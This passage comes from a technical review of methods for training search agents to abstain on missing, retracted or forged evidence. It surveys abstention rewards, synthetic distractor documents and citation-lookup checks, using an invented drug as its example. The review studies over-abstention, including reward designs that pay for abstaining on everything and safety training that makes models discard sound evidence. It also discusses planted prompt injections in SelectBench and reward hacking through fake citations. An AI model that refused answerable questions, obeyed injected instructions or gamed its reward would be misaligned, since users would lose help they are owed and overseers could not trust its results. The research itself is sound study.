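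A fixed reward for abstaining worked even worse without a warm start. A reward of only 0.05 produced agents that abstained on 99.9% of questions and got none right, although by the threshold argument they should answer whenever they have more than a 5% chance of being right. This probably happened because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of rewards within each group of attempts. An untrained search agent gets no right answers in many groups, and in those groups a tiny reward for abstaining has the same effect as a large one. After a warm start, more groups contained a right answer, and fixed rewards no longer caused a collapse.

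These are the results after a warm start:

| Reward for abstaining | Accuracy | Abstained | Precision | RA-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% | 0.556 |
| Fixed, 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% | 0.553 |
| Fixed, 0.4 | 46.9% | 33.8% | 70.8% | 0.561 |
| Fixed, 0.6 | 43.8% | 42.1% | 75.0% | 0.550 |
| Fixed, 0.8 | 42.6% | 44.1% | 74.7% | 0.540 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 38.3% | 73.8% | 0.561 |
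| AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 48.4% | 30.6% | 69.9% | 0.568 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.25 | 50.9% | 22.5% | 66.4% | 0.573 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% | 0.585 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.125 | 54.5% | 12.5% | 62.8% | 0.582 |

The best setting, γ = 0.2, raised precision from 0.559 to 0.662 and lowered accuracy from 0.552 to 0.529. Per 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from 436 to 279 and right answers fell by 23, so on balance about seven of every eight additional abstentions replaced an error. Nearly all the lost accuracy came from 2WikiMultiHopQA, where it fell from 59.1% to 50.8%. Accuracy rose by one point on HotpotQA, which was not part of the training data, and barely changed on MuSiQue.

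Comparing AWA-RL with an agent that almost never abstains exaggerates AWA-RL's advantage, because any sensible reward for abstaining raises precision. A fairer comparison is with a fixed reward that leads to about as much abstention. The agent with a fixed reward of 0.2 abstained on 23.9% of questions, and the one with γ = 0.25 on 22.5%. AWA-RL was ahead by 2.1 points in accuracy and 1.5 in precision. This advantage is modest, and part of it could be chance, since there is only one figure per setting and no error ranges. The value γ = 0.2 is also the best of several on the same questions used for the comparison.

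The results with fixed abstention rewards also show that agents follow the threshold only loosely. An agent that receives a reward of 0.8 for abstaining should answer only when it is more than 80% sure, so well over 80% of its answers should be right, but only 74.7% were.

AWA-RL's advantage is clearer without a warm start, because fixed rewards for abstaining failed completely in that setting. Compared with no reward for abstaining, γ = 0.2 raised precision from 50.0% to 59.1% but lowered accuracy from 49.3% to 45.9%. With γ = 1, both fell, precision to 47.5% and accuracy to 32.2%, seemingly because the agent had too little "courage" to learn to search.

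### GRACE: a reward for judging the evidence

AWA-RL rewards abstention according to how often the agent used to be right. *GRACE* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rewards a model for correctly judging whether the passages it is given contain enough evidence. The model does not search. It receives a question with three retrieved passages and must either quote the supporting sentences and answer from them, or declare the evidence insufficient. If it declares the evidence insufficient, it may still offer an answer from memory with a warning, so this form of abstention is weaker than withholding an answer.

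For training, Zhao and colleagues ran several different retrieval systems on each question and divided the results into two halves. In one half, they made sure that the passages containing the evidence were present. In the other, they replaced them with distracting passages. They therefore knew which judgement was correct in every case, and could award points in stages:

| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
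| Wrong format | 0 |
| Right format, wrong judgement of the evidence | 0.5 |
| Correctly declares the evidence insufficient | 1.5 |
| Correctly treats the evidence as sufficient | 1.5 plus a content score |

The content score measures how closely the quoted sentences and the final answer match the reference text. A model that misjudges the evidence gets no content score, even if it guesses the right answer from memory.

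This reward also has a threshold, but it applies to the model's confidence in the evidence rather than in its answer. Let *s* be the probability that the evidence is sufficient and *c* the content score the model can expect if it is. On average, the model earns 0.5 + *s*(1 + *c*) if it treats the evidence as sufficient and 0.5 + (1 − *s*) if it declares it insufficient. Treating the evidence as sufficient therefore gives a higher expected reward when *s* > 1/(2 + *c*). With an expected content score of 0.5, the model should answer from the passages if it is more than 40% sure that they suffice.

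Zhao and colleagues also divide by the group's standard deviation, but the division does less harm in their method. All attempts in a group see the same passages, so declaring the passages insufficient is either right for every attempt or wrong for every attempt. The division may change how strongly training pushes the model towards or away from abstaining, but not the direction. In Yang and colleagues' failed groups, however, the push is always towards abstaining, even if the question was worth answering.

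The tests used HotpotQA and QASPER, a set of questions about academic papers. The table shows how often the model answered correctly when the evidence was sufficient, and how often it said the evidence was insufficient when that was true. Another language model judged the responses.

| Model | QASPER, evidence sufficient | QASPER, insufficient | HotpotQA, sufficient | HotpotQA, insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
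| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 78.8% | 42.2% | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRACE | 74.3% | 74.9% | 91.6% | 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 70.6% | 30.7% | 27.4% | 89.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRACE | 70.1% | 74.5% | 88.9% | 44.6% |

On QASPER, both models became much better at recognising insufficient evidence and lost at most a few points elsewhere. The HotpotQA results were more mixed. Before training, Llama judged the evidence insufficient almost regardless of the evidence provided. GRACE fixed that, but the trained model then missed more than half the cases in which the evidence was insufficient. Its average over the two kinds of question still rose from 58.3% to 66.7%.

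Zhao and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with two other methods, which had opposite failures. ARENA's reward does not account for missing evidence. The model trained with it recognised insufficient evidence on QASPER in only 20.7% of cases, half the rate of the untrained model, as the reward argument predicts. TrustAlign, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, raised recognition of insufficient evidence on HotpotQA to 96.6%, but correct answers from sufficient evidence fell to 11.5%.

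GRACE's own evaluation covers only models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, without repeated runs. The search agents in the comparison, including Search-R1, had only one turn, and a request for another search counted as abstaining. Their lower scores are therefore weak evidence of how they would perform if they could keep searching. The method also needs training questions for which someone has already marked the sentences that contain the evidence.

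### Question difficulty and source reliability

One objection to AWA-RL is that its reward depends on how hard a question is, not on whether the sources are sound. Suppose that before abstention training, the agent used the genuine trial of the invented drug melvatine to answer the question correctly in 90% of attempts. With γ = 0.2, abstaining would earn 1 − 0.9^0.2, or about 0.02. This reward would stay the same if the publisher then retracted the trial, because it is calculated from the agent's earlier accuracy on the question. The agent would have learned to answer questions of this kind even with a 3% chance of being right. Abstaining earns the least on questions the agent usually gets right, so those are the ones on which it would be most likely to rely on a forged or retracted source.

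Under AWA-RL, whether the agent gains by abstaining depends on both the reward for abstaining and its chance of being right in the current attempt, which depends on what it has just read. The agent could therefore still learn to abstain when a search goes badly, however hard the question is. The results for each dataset offer a way to check this, because an agent that had only learned to recognise hard questions would abstain most on the hardest dataset.

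| Dataset | Accuracy with no payment for abstaining, warm start | Abstained, γ = 0.2, warm start | Accuracy with no payment, no warm start | Abstained, γ = 0.2, no warm start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 39.2% | 13.7% | 27.9% | 38.7% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 59.1% | 34.1% | 56.3% | 16.3% |
| HotpotQA | 67.4% | 9.7% | 63.6% | 18.7% |

The agent abstained most on the hardest dataset when it was trained without a warm start. With a warm start, it abstained far more on 2WikiMultiHopQA than on MuSiQue, although MuSiQue is much harder, so it was responding to something other than difficulty. The reward may not have caused this pattern, because agents trained only by imitation, with 10% of the examples ending in abstention, also abstained more on 2WikiMultiHopQA (22.8%) than on MuSiQue (5.8%). Perhaps failed searches are easier to recognise on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

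Zhang, Fan and colleagues give an example of justified abstention that fits this reading. An agent has to find how many miles of highway there are in the city where a Chinese emperor greeted a certain guest. It identifies the city as Nanjing and finds a figure for the density of its road network but none for the total length. It considers estimating the total, but instead reports that it doesn't have enough information. Noticing a gap in the evidence is a useful skill, but the agent has no reason here to doubt anything it has read.

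AWA-RL's training would not have taught it to doubt a source, because the collection it searched was ordinary Wikipedia, without planted, withdrawn or superseded documents. In such a collection, a passage that plainly states an answer usually means the search has succeeded. The agent therefore has good reason to trust clear statements, but a competent forgery also makes clear statements. Zhang, Fan and colleagues also removed every question that their agent got wrong in all trial attempts. The agent learns nothing from those questions under a right-or-wrong reward, but when abstaining is rewarded, they are the questions where abstaining is most clearly right. Even when evidence is only missing, the habit of abstaining may not carry over to other settings. Yang and colleagues ran the released AWA-RL weights on 507 questions with deleted evidence, under a limit of four searches, and recorded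 no explicit abstentions.

So the objection accurately describes AWA-RL, but a developer could use the formula differently, by estimating *p* separately for each version of the document collection. If a forged trial report cut the agent's success rate on the melvatine question from 90% to 18%, the reward for abstaining on that version would rise from 0.02 to 0.29. The reward would then depend on the documents as well as the question. But where the genuine trial report is still in the collection, the agent should keep searching and find it, and a higher reward for abstaining would make it more likely to abstain instead.

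GRACE avoids part of the problem because its reward depends on the passages, not on the model's record. But it counts evidence as "sufficient" when the marked passage is present, and all its passages are genuine. A model trained this way would treat a forged passage that clearly states an answer as sufficient. Teaching it otherwise would require adding such forgeries to the training data and labeling them as grounds for distrust.

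## Making training examples from fake, stale and conflicting documents

A reward for sound abstention works only if developers know whether the agent should abstain on each training question. Ordinary question sets don't include that information, so developers have to create it. They take a question whose evidence they have already identified, change the documents the agent can find, and work out the new correct response.

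### From one question to a set of examples

For the melvatine question, the clean collection contains a trial report (A) that answers it, and a guideline (B) and a leaflet (C) that don't. Before changing anything, the developer should check that A supports the answer and that neither B nor C does. If A doesn't support the answer, every example built on it will have a wrong label. If B or C also contains the answer, the question will still be answerable after A is deleted.

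After that, the developer can remove a document, alter one or add one. A finished set might look like this:

| Documents the agent can find | Correct response | Bad habit the example discourages |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Yes, from A | Abstaining on every medical question |
| B, C | Abstain | Answering from documents that are merely on the topic |
| A, B, C, ten reports on other drugs | Yes, from A | Abstaining because the results are messy |
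| A, B, C, a notice retracting A | Abstain and mention the notice | Ignoring retractions |
| A, B, C, a notice retracting an unrelated trial | Yes, from A | Abstaining whenever a retraction turns up |
| A, B, C, a notice retracting A, a second sound trial that agrees with A | Yes, from the second trial | Giving up a conclusion when one of its supports fails |
| A (marked as interim), B, C, the final report, which found no benefit | No, from the final report | Stopping at the first clear result |
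| A, B, C, a forged trial that found harm, a registry entry showing that its registration number belongs to another study | Yes, from A | Treating every trial report as genuine |
| A, B, C, a second sound trial that found no benefit | Report the disagreement | Picking whichever trial came up first |

Several of these examples look alike but need opposite responses. With only the first of the three retraction examples in the set, for instance, an agent could answer correctly just by reacting to the word "retracted".

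The correct response must also depend on something the agent can see. Suppose ten examples each contain a trial report that looks like A, but the developer has forged the report in three of them and labelled those three "abstain". The agent can't tell these three from the other seven. Depending on the penalty for errors, training will push it to answer all ten or abstain on all ten, and it will learn nothing about forgery either way. This is why the forged trial in the table comes with a registry entry. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem by treating their edited passages as true.

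### Kinds of distracting document

Training needs thousands of such documents, so developers usually have a language model write them. Tao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RAGShaper*, start with an entry in Wikipedia and let a model explore outwards from it, collecting facts and writing distracting documents as it goes. A model then writes a question that requires the collected facts. The distractors come in four types, each meant to train a different skill:

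- A near-double covers the right topic in the wrong version, such as a company's 2025 financial report when the question is about 2024. The agent has to check dates and identifiers.
- A false shortcut replaces a chain of reasoning with a direct claim. If a virus causes fever and the fever causes weakness, the distractor might be a statement that nobody knows whether the virus causes weakness. The agent has to look for the middle step.
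- Scattered evidence gives only part of the answer in each document, such as one year's results when the question is how many years a company has been profitable. The agent has to keep collecting.
- A subjective document presents a false claim as a personal opinion, such as a feeling that a drug is useless when it is 95% effective. The agent has to separate opinion from fact.

The virus example is also bait for needless abstention, because an agent that believes it has a ready-made reason to give up.

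Tao and colleagues insert these documents into a teacher model's search results so that the training runs include them. Two distractors appear in the first search. They never appear in two searches in a row, and otherwise each later search has a 50% chance of including them. The teacher isn't told about them. Tao and colleagues then keep only the runs that end in the right answer and train smaller models to imitate them. The training data therefore contain many examples of reaching the right answer despite a distractor and none of abstaining.

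A model trained on 4,500 of these runs gave exactly the right answer to 48.8% of questions on average across four ordinary question sets, compared with 42.3% for a model trained on 4,500 examples based on human-written questions. A more lenient score, which gives credit for partly matching answers, rose only from 58.0 to 59.8. The two training sets differ in their questions as well as their distractors, so these results don't show how much the distractors contributed.

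*MIRAGE* (2026) describes a defence against misinformation in retrieved text, along with a protocol for testing it. The protocol doesn't write new documents. It makes small edits to real passages, keeping most of the words and a neutral tone, and gives the system a clean, a mixed or a fully polluted set of the same size. The edits fall into four families. *Trust Before Fusion* (2026), which tests systems that read both text and images, also uses four families and defines them by what happens to the facts. Applied to document A, they might look like this:

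| Family | Change | Edit to the melvatine trial |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | Changes a fact that can be checked | The trial had 300 patients instead of 3,000 |
| Conflicting | Contradicts a key fact in the clean evidence | Melvatine raised the risk of a second stroke |
| Misleading | Uses selective framing or partial truths to support a wrong conclusion | The report covers only the first month, before the groups differed |
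| Fabricated | Adds plausible details that don't exist | A safety board stopped the trial early |

RAGShaper's types are useful for deciding what to teach, and these families are useful for checking that the false documents are varied. Whether the agent should abstain depends on what evidence is left, not on either scheme. RAGShaper leaves the genuine documents in place and adds distractors from a separate store, so the question remains answerable. Every passage in MIRAGE's fully polluted set has been altered, so an agent that can find nothing else may have no sound basis for an answer.

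### SelectBench

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Selective Evidence Adoption from Contaminated Retrieval Results*, mix good and bad text within a single search result. Their training set, SelectBench, has 1,300 examples built from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Each keeps the evidence that supports the answer and adds contaminated text of one or more kinds:

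- a wrong summary that reads like an answer
- a wrong entity that superficially matches the question
- stale or misleading information
- unsafe advice about which evidence to use
- bait for needless abstention
- a planted instruction to the model, known as a prompt injection.

Each example also lists the accepted answers and the phrases the model must not adopt. Chen, Li and colleagues reviewed every example once and 1,105 of them twice. They discarded 646 candidates, 377 of them because their evidence overlapped with the test set.

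The model, Qwen3.5-4B, must call a search tool that returns the same prepared text for every query. The model scores 1 for an answer that is correct, complete and free of planted content, −1 if it adopts planted content or skips the search, and 0 otherwise. Very long responses lose points. One version of the training detects planted content by matching phrases, and the other uses a language model as judge.

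| Result on 325 test questions | Untrained | Phrase matching | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and free of planted content | 22.5% | 25.5% | 26.5% |
| Correct, with or without planted content | 84.9% | 84.9% | 86.8% |
| Adopted planted content | 72.6% | 69.2% | 68.9% |
| Followed a planted instruction (275 questions) | 5.1% | 6.5% | 5.8% |

The improvements are small, and none is statistically significant after Chen, Li and colleagues correct for the nine comparisons. They ran each version of the training only once. Because the untrained model abstained needlessly on only 3 of the 325 questions, the test could show little about whether the bait for needless abstention was useful.

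The high rate of adopted content partly reflects strict scoring. The test checks both the model's reasoning and its answer for forbidden phrases, and allows them only if a negation comes shortly before or a word such as "false" comes shortly after. A model that reasons "the summary gives 1912, but the official record gives 1921" could fail for mentioning 1912. Using phrase matching as the training reward penalizes the model for openly weighing a false claim, which a careful agent ought to do.

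The reward also happens to favour abstaining on every question. If the training questions were about as hard as the test questions, the untrained model would average about −0.5 (0.22 − 0.73) for answering, but 0 for abstaining without repeating any planted text. The trained models still hardly ever abstained, probably because the untrained model abstained too rarely for reinforcement learning to strengthen the behaviour.

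After training, Chen, Li and colleagues found a bug in the program that generated their test set. The program could insert a sentence that didn't support the answer where an example should have contained supporting evidence. Fixing the bug changed the evidence in 233 of the 325 test examples. The figures above come from the corrected test set, and the training data didn't change. An agent that rightly abstained on a faulty example for lack of evidence would have failed it. The same bug in a training set would teach agents to answer when their evidence is inadequate.

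A pilot experiment with 100 examples of each kind suggests that stale text is not always hard to handle. Qwen3.5-4B used the good evidence and ignored the bad in all 100 examples with outdated text, but in only 30 of those with unsafe text. It rejected everything in 55 of the unsafe examples, and a larger 9-billion-parameter model did so in 70. Chen, Li and colleagues suspect that safety training causes these rejections. If so, learning to refuse harmful content can also make a model discard sound evidence.

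### Labels based on what the model knows

All the labels so far depend on the documents. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, also take into account what the model can answer from memory. They ask it each question several times without documents, and count the answer as known if the share of correct responses exceeds a threshold. GPT-4o then judges whether the retrieved passages contain or imply the answer. This gives four groups, each with its own preferred and rejected responses:

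| Model knows the answer | Passages contain it | Preferred response | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The right answer | "I don't know" |
| Yes | No | The right answer | The wrong answer the model gives after reading the passages; "I don't know" |
| No | Yes | The right answer | Wrong answers with and without the passages; "I don't know" |
| No | No | "I don't know" | Wrong answers with and without the passages; the right answer |

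In the last group, even the right answer counts as a bad response, because the model could only have guessed it.

Sun and colleagues train on 10,000 such pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. They write the loss for each pair as

−log σ(τ(*r*₊ − *r*₋)),

where *r*₊ and *r*₋ are the model's log-probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses, τ is a scaling constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the gap between the two grows. Since a model can widen the gap just by making the rejected response less likely, Sun and colleagues also train it to imitate the preferred responses. Without that addition, their 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model abstained on only 3.5% of questions in the last group. A third part of the loss trains it to predict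 which group a question belongs to.

The starting model, which other researchers had trained to cope with irrelevant passages, never abstained. After further training, it abstained on 65.0% of questions for which neither its memory nor the passages had the answer, and 61.7% of its abstentions were justified. On the other questions, the share of correct answers fell from 70.2% to 63.7%. Together, these figures imply that it abstained on about 21% of the questions it had the means to answer. This false-abstention rate is high, though on balance about two-thirds of those abstentions replaced answers that would have been wrong.

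Training worked better when Sun and colleagues based the preferred response on both the passages and the model's memory. Using only the passages lowered the share of questions handled correctly (answered correctly or rightly declined) from 64.1% to 58.9%, and using only the model's memory lowered it to 45.8%. When they left out the group in which neither source had the answer, the model stopped abstaining altogether.

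The scheme checks whether a passage contains the right answer, but not whether another passage contradicts it or whether the publisher has retracted it. If a genuine trial and a forged one disagree about melvatine, the passages still count as containing the answer, and the label doesn't help the model choose between them. The second group in the table also trains the model to rely on its memory over the passages, which is useful against forgeries but harmful when the facts have changed since the model's training.

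### Sufficient evidence in noise

False abstention is a predictable result of training on examples like these. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2026) splits a search agent into a searcher, which gathers documents, and a generator, which answers or abstains. The searcher gets a point if the evidence is sufficient and the generator doesn't abstain. The generator gets a point for answering correctly when the evidence is sufficient or for abstaining when it isn't.

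The generator's reward makes abstaining attractive. If *s* is the probability that the evidence is sufficient and *a* the probability of a right answer when it is, answering earns *sa* on average and abstaining earns 1 − *s*. Answering is therefore better only when

*s* > 1/(1 + *a*).

A generator that gets half its answers right from sufficient evidence should answer only if it estimates a more than 67% chance that the evidence suffices. If it gets a quarter right, the threshold rises to 80%. A weak generator therefore has an incentive to abstain on anything difficult, which leaves it with little practice at reading difficult evidence.

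Park and colleagues counter this with hard positives, which add irrelevant or loosely related documents to sufficient evidence. The correct response is still to answer, so the generator can no longer score well by answering only when the evidence is clean. They also make the argument mathematically, for a generator that answers whenever the evidence is no harder than some cut-off. If all the sufficient evidence in training is fairly easy, and a higher cut-off would also let in insufficient evidence, the best cut-off stays low. Once hard positives that the generator can sometimes answer make up a large enough part of the training data, every best cut-off is higher.

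In Park and colleagues' experiments, a generator trained without hard positives answered less often during training when the evidence was sufficient. The average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model on seven question sets fell from 47.2% to 44.6%, even though they had turned abstention off for that test. They attribute the drop to the generator abstaining too much in training and so never learning to answer from messy evidence.

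However, the added documents are harmless. Park and colleagues acknowledge that real search results may be misleading or contradictory, and that during training they judge sufficiency mainly by whether a document contains the text of the right answer. A report of a retracted trial that states the answer would therefore count as sufficient, as would a page that mentions the answer only to deny it.

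### The mix and order of examples

Developers also have to decide how many examples of each kind to include and in what order. More examples of abstention don't reliably produce more abstention, as AWA-RL's mixing experiments showed. Huang, Madala and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Distractor Documents in Multi-Hop QA with Reinforcement and Curriculum Learning*, varied how much irrelevant text surrounded the evidence. Their model, RAG-RL, starts from Qwen2.5-7B and learns through GRPO to answer and to cite the passages it used. The hardest examples contain all the retrieved distractors, and the easiest at most one. These are the combined scores for answers and citations on MuSiQue, with up to 18 distractors per question:

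| Training examples | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 25.6 |
| All at the hardest level | 46.2 |
| Evenly spread, sorted from easy to hard | 51.1 |
| Evenly spread, shuffled | 51.1 |
| Half easiest, half hardest | 54.5 |

Adding easy examples clearly helped, even though the test questions were all hard. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model learns citation faster when it doesn't also have to find the right passages. Sorting the examples from easy to hard made no difference on these questions, and it changed the score by less than half a point when the test contained only relevant passages. They say their results don't conclusively support this ordering. They tested it on only one dataset and one mix of difficulties, so the results don't rule out a benefit elsewhere.

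Every example, easy or hard, contained all the evidence needed to answer. The study therefore provides no direct evidence on the best order of examples for teaching abstention. Huang and colleagues recommend adding examples for which "unanswerable" is the right response.

### When one support fails and another remains

The clearest evidence that the choice of training examples matters comes from *Learning When to Withdraw* (Abouzahra, 2026), a study of office tasks. It uses NAQD-Env, a simulated purchasing department in which an agent has prepared actions such as placing an order. Each action depends on facts and permissions that can change. For example, a supplier's certificate may turn out to be invalid, or a manager may revoke a budget. The agent should suspend any action whose facts or permissions no longer hold, leave the others alone, and resume a suspended action once someone has fixed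 the problem. At every step, it chooses one of eight options for each action, and the simulator calculates which option is correct.

Some actions can be justified by any one of several documents. If either of two certificates is enough for an order, losing one shouldn't stop the order. Likewise, if two independent trials each support an answer about melvatine, the agent should still give that answer when one of them is retracted.

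Abouzahra trained four versions of Qwen2.5-3B to imitate correct decisions. One used an original set of 3,000 scenarios, none of which had surviving alternative support. The other three used an enriched set of the same size, in which 18% of scenarios had such support, and differed from one another only in prompt wording. All the prompts stated the rule about alternative support and gave a worked example.

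The test included 34 actions that had lost one support but still had another. The model with the original training wrongly suspended 26 of them, while the enriched models suspended 0, 1 and 1. The rule in the prompt was evidently not enough for a model whose training included no examples of an action remaining in place after losing a support. Three models without this training made no such errors, but they also suspended at most 6% of the actions they should have suspended.

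An overall score would have hidden the problem. The original model made the correct decision 84% of the time on average in the group of scenarios where it made these 26 errors. Across all the scenarios from new families, it scored 79%, compared with 54–63% for the models without this training.

Enrichment was less successful with permissions. Some permissions in the simulation lapse when the one they derive from is revoked, while others remain valid. The enriched training set contained roughly equal numbers of both, and the original set contained neither. In one test, the enriched models correctly suspended 26–41 of the 55 actions whose permission had lapsed, compared with 13 for the original model. But they kept only 6–9 of the 18 actions whose permission was still valid, compared with 12. They had become more likely to suspend actions without reliably learning the difference, so training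 on both kinds of case doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to tell them apart.

The training also made some behaviour worse. Neither training set covered the rule that the model should reduce the scope of an action when two actions together would break a policy. In one test, the untrained 3-billion-parameter model applied this rule correctly in 15 of 21 cases, but the four trained versions did so in only 0–6. The trained versions also failed to report any illegitimate events in the tests, although about a quarter of the training steps included such a report, and Abouzahra doesn't know why.

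The study included only one training run per version, so it doesn't measure how much the results vary by chance. Abouzahra considers a difference of 25 actions out of 34 unlikely to be luck, and two earlier models with the original kind of training made the same error on 15 and 16 of 34 actions. The enriched set also differed from the original in several ways at once, and its design evolved alongside earlier evaluations. For search agents, the main limit is that the simulator tells the agent which facts still hold and which messages are authentic, so the models had to work out what follows from a failed support without having to discover the failure themselves.

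Abouzahra recommends training on matched cases that need opposite treatment, such as a failed premise with and without an alternative. This is good advice for retracted papers too, but the results for permissions show that developers still have to test both sides of each rule separately.

### Learning the style of the fakes

Abouzahra notes that the 26 errors could come from a shortcut in which the model reacts to the mention of a failed support without checking for another. The outputs alone can't confirm this. A similar shortcut can arise whenever the false documents in a training set share a feature besides being false.

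Suppose one language model wrote all the fake documents in a training set and people wrote all the genuine ones. If some phrase appears in 95% of the fakes and 5% of the genuine documents, an agent can classify 95% of the documents correctly without checking any facts. But if the agent is then used on a collection where many honest authors use a language model and many forgers don't, the phrase might appear in half of each group. The same rule would then be right only half the time, a drop that the agent's developers could not have predicted from its training score.

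An agent can also detect fakes from clues other than style. If the developer always adds fakes to the clean documents, a longer list of results reveals that fakes are present. If the fakes always contradict the other documents, the agent can learn to side with the majority, which fails when someone plants several copies of a false claim. RAGShaper's subjective documents could teach an agent to treat the first person as a sign of falsehood. MIRAGE's protocol removes some of these clues by editing real passages lightly, keeping the tone neutral and holding the number of passages constant.

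Developers can also have the model that wrote the fakes rewrite the genuine documents, and use each style and layout for both true and false claims, so that style doesn't reveal which documents are fake. To check this, they can train a simple classifier on the wording alone. If the classifier can pick out the fakes, the agent probably can too. A final test should use fakes from a different writer or model, since a shortcut that works on one generator's output may fail on another's.

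As fake documents become more convincing, the agent can learn less from their text and increasingly has to learn to look for outside evidence, such as a registry entry or a publisher's notice.

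## Looking up whether a cited paper exists and still stands

A paper's text is poor evidence of whether the paper is genuine or still valid. A forger can imitate a trial report down to the patient numbers, and a retraction doesn't change copies that people saved or reposted earlier. An agent that finds the trial of melvatine, the made-up stroke drug, on a university server may read the complete original text and see no sign that the publisher retracted it last year.

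Checking a paper's text for errors doesn't help much in deciding whether it still stands. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open models whether articles from eight journals contained clear errors in their methods. Gemma 3 27B reported such errors in 97–100% of the articles, depending on the journal, and GPT-OSS 120B in 58–95%. A manual check of 30 articles found plausible errors in two. An agent that distrusted every paper in which it found errors would have few papers left to answer from.

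Citation counts are no better a guide. *Metadata analysis of retracted fake papers in Naunyn-Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology* compared fakes from that journal with a reference group of papers. Other researchers cited the fakes an average of 2.1 times a year and the papers in the reference group 2.2 times. The fakes themselves cited an average of 2.6 retracted publications and the other papers 0.1, but an agent can discover this difference only by looking up the references.

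A lookup in outside records can show whether an identifier leads to a publication, whether the title and other details match, and whether the publisher has issued a retraction notice. It can't show that the findings are true. *Fake publications in biomedical science* (Sabel, Knaack and colleagues, 2025) describes "paper mills", businesses that mass-produce fake papers and sell them to scientists, physicians and students. A fake paper that a journal has published and not yet retracted will pass all of these checks.

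### Checking one trial report

Suppose an agent wants to rely on document A, the melvatine trial. It can consult three sources. Crossref registers digital object identifiers (DOIs), the permanent codes that publishers give to articles, together with details such as title and authors. OpenAlex is an open index of scholarly work. Retraction Watch, a news site about retractions, built a database of them that Crossref now distributes. The check might go like this:

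1. *Resolve the identifier.* The agent looks up A's DOI at Crossref and compares the registered title with the title on the document. If the DOI belongs to a paper on knee surgery, the citation is wrong, though perhaps only because of a typing error.
2. *Search by title.* If A has no DOI, or the DOI leads nowhere or to another paper, the agent searches Crossref and OpenAlex for the title and first author.
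3. *Compare the details.* A misspelled name or a wrong year does no harm if everything else still points to one real paper. A real title combined with the authors of a different paper is more serious, because no such paper exists.
4. *Look for a retraction.* The agent checks the Retraction Watch data and OpenAlex's own retraction flag.
5. *Read the notice.* If there is one, the agent needs its date, the reason for it and what exactly the publisher has withdrawn.

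The rule in step 3 comes from *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), which also counts a citation as fabricated if its DOI works but belongs to a different paper from the one described. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) reports that OpenAlex flagged 392 of 397 retracted papers, which is some evidence that the flags in step 4 are reliable. But publishers had retracted all 397 at least two years before the lookup, so the result doesn't show how soon a new retraction appears in the index.

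A program can do the comparison in step 3 automatically, but it needs a rule for how much mismatch to tolerate. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a student report from Stanford University, uses a score for references without a working DOI:

score = (2*t* + *a*)/3 + *y* + 0.3*j*

Here *t*, *a* and *j* measure how similar the title, authors and journal are to those of a registered paper, on a scale that appears to run from 0 to 100. The year adds *y* = 40 points if it matches exactly, 15 if it is one year off and 5 if it is two years off. The program accepts a reference if the title similarity is above 70 and the score is at least 70. A reference with a real title and the right year but entirely wrong authors and journal scores 200/3 + 40, or about 107, and passes, whereas Naboulsi's rule would reject many such references.

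On a test set of 47 references, Goyal's program accepted no invented ones and rejected about 7.7% of the real ones. Naboulsi's results suggest that automatic checks can do considerably worse on more varied material. In that study, a program checked citations against five databases. A person then checked 20 of the citations it had passed and found that eight were fabricated. Naboulsi therefore had a language model with web search re-examine 6,852 of the passed citations, and the model classified 27% as fabricated. However, in a separate sample of 60 citations that the model had classified as fabricated, 12 were real.

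### When the lookup finds nothing

A paper that is missing from an index may still exist. Scholarly indexes don't cover US case law, for example, so a genuine court opinion will appear fabricated if a program searches only those indexes. Naboulsi therefore adds a legal database, and labels a case that is missing there "unverifiable" instead of "fabricated". Many guidelines, theses and hospital leaflets could also be missing from scholarly indexes.

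A failed lookup is stronger evidence that a reference is invented when invented references are common. Suppose an index misses 7.7% of real references, as Goyal's program did, and never matches an invented one. If 100 out of 1,000 references are invented, the lookup will fail on those 100 and on 69 real ones, so 59% of the failures are invented references. If only 10 are invented, it will fail on those 10 and on 76 real ones, so the share drops to 12%.

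An agent that can't find document A should try another index or the publisher's site. If it still can't find A, it should treat A as unconfirmed. If a second, confirmed trial answers the question, the agent can use that trial instead. If the answer depends on A alone, the agent should abstain and explain that it could not confirm the trial exists. It should call the trial fake only if it has positive evidence, such as a registration number that belongs to another study.

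A blocked or failed query provides no information about the paper. In Naboulsi's second check, the language model could not reach a verdict on 188 of the 6,852 citations, and for at least 45 of them it reported that a site had refused access. An agent that treats refused access as evidence that a paper doesn't exist will distrust journals because they have paywalls.

A lookup usually finds the paper and no retraction notice. In that case the agent can use the paper, but it should not take the lack of a notice as a sign of quality, since the journal may have missed a problem or may still be investigating one.

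### Invented references inside real papers

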